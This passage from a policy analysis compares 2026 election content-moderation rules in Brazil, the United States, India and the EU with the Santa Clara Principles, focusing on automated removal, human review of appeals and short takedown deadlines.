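TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) made the latest changes in March. Platforms must take down four kinds of content without waiting for a court order: false claims that discredit the voting system, incitement to crimes against the democratic state, calls to overturn the constitutional order, and political violence against women. The court's later instructions tie this duty to sponsored content. The platform must give the user its reasons and a way to appeal, but the resolution does not require a person to decide the appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the content by showing that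 it was lawful.

Some of the new rules are hard to follow without automation. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may post new AI-generated or AI-altered material that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Platforms must remove violations immediately. To do this, they have to identify the person, detect the use of AI and work out whether the material is new, during the busiest days of the campaign.

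Platforms can also become liable if they know that a court has banned content and leave up copies or substantially equivalent material. Hash matching works for exact copies, but it is harder to decide whether a post with a changed caption is still "substantially equivalent".

Real people's accounts have stronger protection. Platforms may delete profiles on their own initiative only if they are fake or automated, and a court that orders a profile's removal must hear a defence. However, a platform could mistake a real campaign's profile for a bot and delete it.

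The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) counted the due-process and transparency duties among the resolution's advances. Its reservations included the 72-hour ban and a rule that lets judges shift the burden of proof in cases about AI-generated content. Under this rule, an accused person may have to show how they used AI and that the information was true.

### What the compliance plans had to contain

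The resolution also required platforms to file compliance plans. TSE (2026) published instructions on 30 July that gave services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil until 16 August to file. Companies had to describe how their software finds and removes risky content, and how they use human review "when applicable". They therefore had to disclose any human review they used, but the instructions did not require it for every decision.

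Other parts go further than the EU's rules. The plans had to:

- refer to the rate of false positives, though a company could use qualitative indicators if it couldn't measure the rate exactly
- distinguish legitimate coordination from networks of fake accounts, and explain when a person reviews the evidence
- include a backup for the automatic shutdown of paid ads before voting, with a maximum time for staff to suspend the ads manually
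- assess the platform's ability to respond to exceptionally serious content on voting weekends.

Under the instructions, a company's own word is not sufficient proof, and the court can order a technical audit. Companies must also publish a measure of results for each step they take, but may keep sensitive technical details confidential. Yet when the Oversight Board criticised Meta over missing figures in October, the company was still publishing only totals, such as the number of accounts it had removed, according to Último Segundo's *Comitê da Meta vê 'falhas recorrentes' na moderação eleitoral* (2026).

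A company that failed to file a plan could lose its permission to sell political ads and face direct demands for data. Mendes (2026), in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*, counted eleven platforms that filed. Jornal do Commercio's *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that the court was still analysing the plans on 9 September, less than four weeks before the first round. If the court asked for changes, the company had at least ten working days to reply. Final reports were due on 19 December, almost two months after the runoff, so they can only improve oversight of the next election.

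### Why the United States has no equivalent

US federal law imposes some narrow duties on platforms, such as removing intimate images posted without consent. It imposes no general duty to moderate election content, explain a removal or offer an appeal to a human. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and from many over what the platforms remove. The Alder County volunteer, who is in the United States, would usually have to rely on the platform's own promises.

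The Constitution also limits what lawmakers can require of platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. Both laws also required explanations for removals, and the Texas law required an appeals process. The Court sent the cases back to lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws were valid. But the majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a main feed is expressive activity, which the First Amendment protects.

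A law that ordered platforms to restore election posts would therefore be hard to defend. Requiring only a human appeal would interfere less, because the platform could still apply its own rules. The Court did not decide how burdensome such a requirement could be.

Automation may complicate this protection. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it uses an AI tool to remove hateful content and lets the tool determine what is hateful. Her question gives companies a legal reason to keep people involved in setting the rules, although it is not a ruling.

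A 2024 California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block certain deceptive, digitally altered content about candidates and election officials near an election, and to remove reported items within 72 hours. It exempted satire, which software struggles to recognise. X and several other plaintiffs challenged the law, and in August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 barred the state from enforcing it against them. Later that month he struck down a companion law, AB 2839, which restricted the distribution of deceptive election content, for violating the First Amendment.

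Courts can block even requirements to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A state that required platforms to report only error rates would have a better argument, because they would not have to explain their views on a political controversy, but the state could still expect a lawsuit.

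### How short deadlines encourage automation

In India, rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 give platforms three hours to comply with a takedown order from a court or an authorised government official, down from 36. For some intimate images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. The rules cover far more than elections. They also require large platforms to use technical measures to check whether users have correctly declared AI-generated content.

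If a platform receives 600 orders on the evening before an Indian state election and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take 150 hours of work. Five reviewers on duty at all times could meet a 36-hour deadline, but a three-hour deadline would require 50. A platform with fewer reviewers would have to use software, obey the orders without checking them, or miss the deadline and risk losing its legal protection.

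The penalties also affect the threshold for removal. If leaving an unlawful post up costs the company 99 times as much as removing a lawful one, removal has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a violation is above 1%. A law could have this effect without mentioning automation. France's Constitutional Council struck down a 2020 law with 24-hour and one-hour removal deadlines partly because it would encourage platforms to remove lawful posts.

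Martins quotes the Brazilian researcher Andressa Michelotti, who warned in August that smaller moderation teams and the court's deadlines might make removing content easier than keeping it up. Something similar happened to ads after the October court order, when Meta suspended ads from NGOs, news outlets and government bodies from 19 to 25 October, according to Jornal do Commercio's *Meta diz ao TSE que cumpriu decisões para garantir igualdade entre campanhas* (2026). Meta said that the order had led to the suspension and that it might also wrongly block authorised advertisers. Meta is the only source linking the breadth of the suspension to the order, so a more careful system might have affected fewer advertisers.

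Slow removal can also be harmful, because a false voting date can do most of its damage in three hours and a company with no deadline may leave it up until after the election. Lawmakers could reduce the pressure by accepting a short holding measure instead of removal and setting an equally short deadline for restoring lawful posts. Another option is a faster court, though a judge still needs enough time and evidence to get the decision right. Courthouse News quotes an estimate that Brazil's electoral court can get content removed in one or two hours, while an ordinary court might take a month.

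### How the Santa Clara Principles compare

The Santa Clara Principles are voluntary standards for content moderation that civil-society groups and academics developed and then expanded in 2021. As Deeplinks quotes them, companies should automate removals and suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". Having people review the results doesn't exempt a company from this standard.

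Under the Principles, companies should also publish how accurate their automated systems are and how that accuracy differs between languages and types of content. They should have appeals reviewed by someone who took no part in the original decision. The Principles recommend considering faster appeals for time-sensitive material, such as political content during an election.

| | EU Digital Services Act | Brazil's 2026 rules | Santa Clara Principles |
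|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person must approve each first decision | No | No | No |
| Human role in appeals | Yes, at least supervision | Not specified | Yes, a new reviewer |
| Error rates | Accuracy indicators, by language for the largest platforms | Plans must refer to false positives | Accuracy by language and type of content |
| Faster appeals near a vote | No fixed deadline | No general deadline | Companies should consider them |

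The Principles are closest to what an election campaign needs, but a user can't enforce them. Verified Voting's June 2026 letter had the same weakness. It asked companies to publish reports before and after the US midterms, with enforcement totals by policy, language and method of detection. It did not specifically ask for the share of those actions that were wrong, so a company could have provided everything requested without revealing its precision or recall.

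### The case against mandatory review, and the replies

Critics of mandatory review argue that it can become a formality, as Green argued about government software. A company can meet a vague duty by having someone approve hundreds of suggestions an hour. The EU's term "supervision" and Brazil's phrase "when applicable" could both allow this.

Lawmakers could regulate the results of human review as well as requiring a person to be involved. They could require companies to test their reviewers, admit outside auditors and publish the findings. Brazil's refusal to accept a company's own claims as proof is a good start. But auditing takes skilled staff, and Martins reports doubts about whether the electoral court could monitor every plan. If a regulator can't read the reports before the election, requiring them does little to protect voters and adds paperwork for companies.

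Mandatory review can also give governments leverage, because an official who can demand records, question reviewers or threaten fines may use that power to protect allies. In India, a government whose party is contesting an election can issue takedown orders about posts that criticise it. Brazil's rules come from judges, which avoids that conflict, but Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* raises concerns about leaving so much power to a small group who also sit on the Supreme Court. Martins notes that in June the electoral court's president, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, granted a request from Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign to suppress an unfavourable poll. The decision explains why rival campaigns would worry about who controls enforcement, though it doesn't prove favouritism.

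Defenders of mandatory review reply that a law can require companies to review posts without requiring them to remove any. It could require a person to answer every campaign's appeal within two hours but let the company decide the outcome. Officials would have less room for manipulation than under a law that lets them order a post's removal. The Brazilian instructions similarly state that their performance measures are not removal quotas.

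Officials could still investigate a company because they disliked its decisions. The Santa Clara Principles address part of this risk by asking companies to tell users when a government was involved in removing their content and to publish figures on government requests. Courts and opposition parties also need access to the regulator's reasons. Without these limits, a government could take a rule meant to help the Alder County volunteer and use it to find out which employee had restored the post, then press the company to replace that employee.
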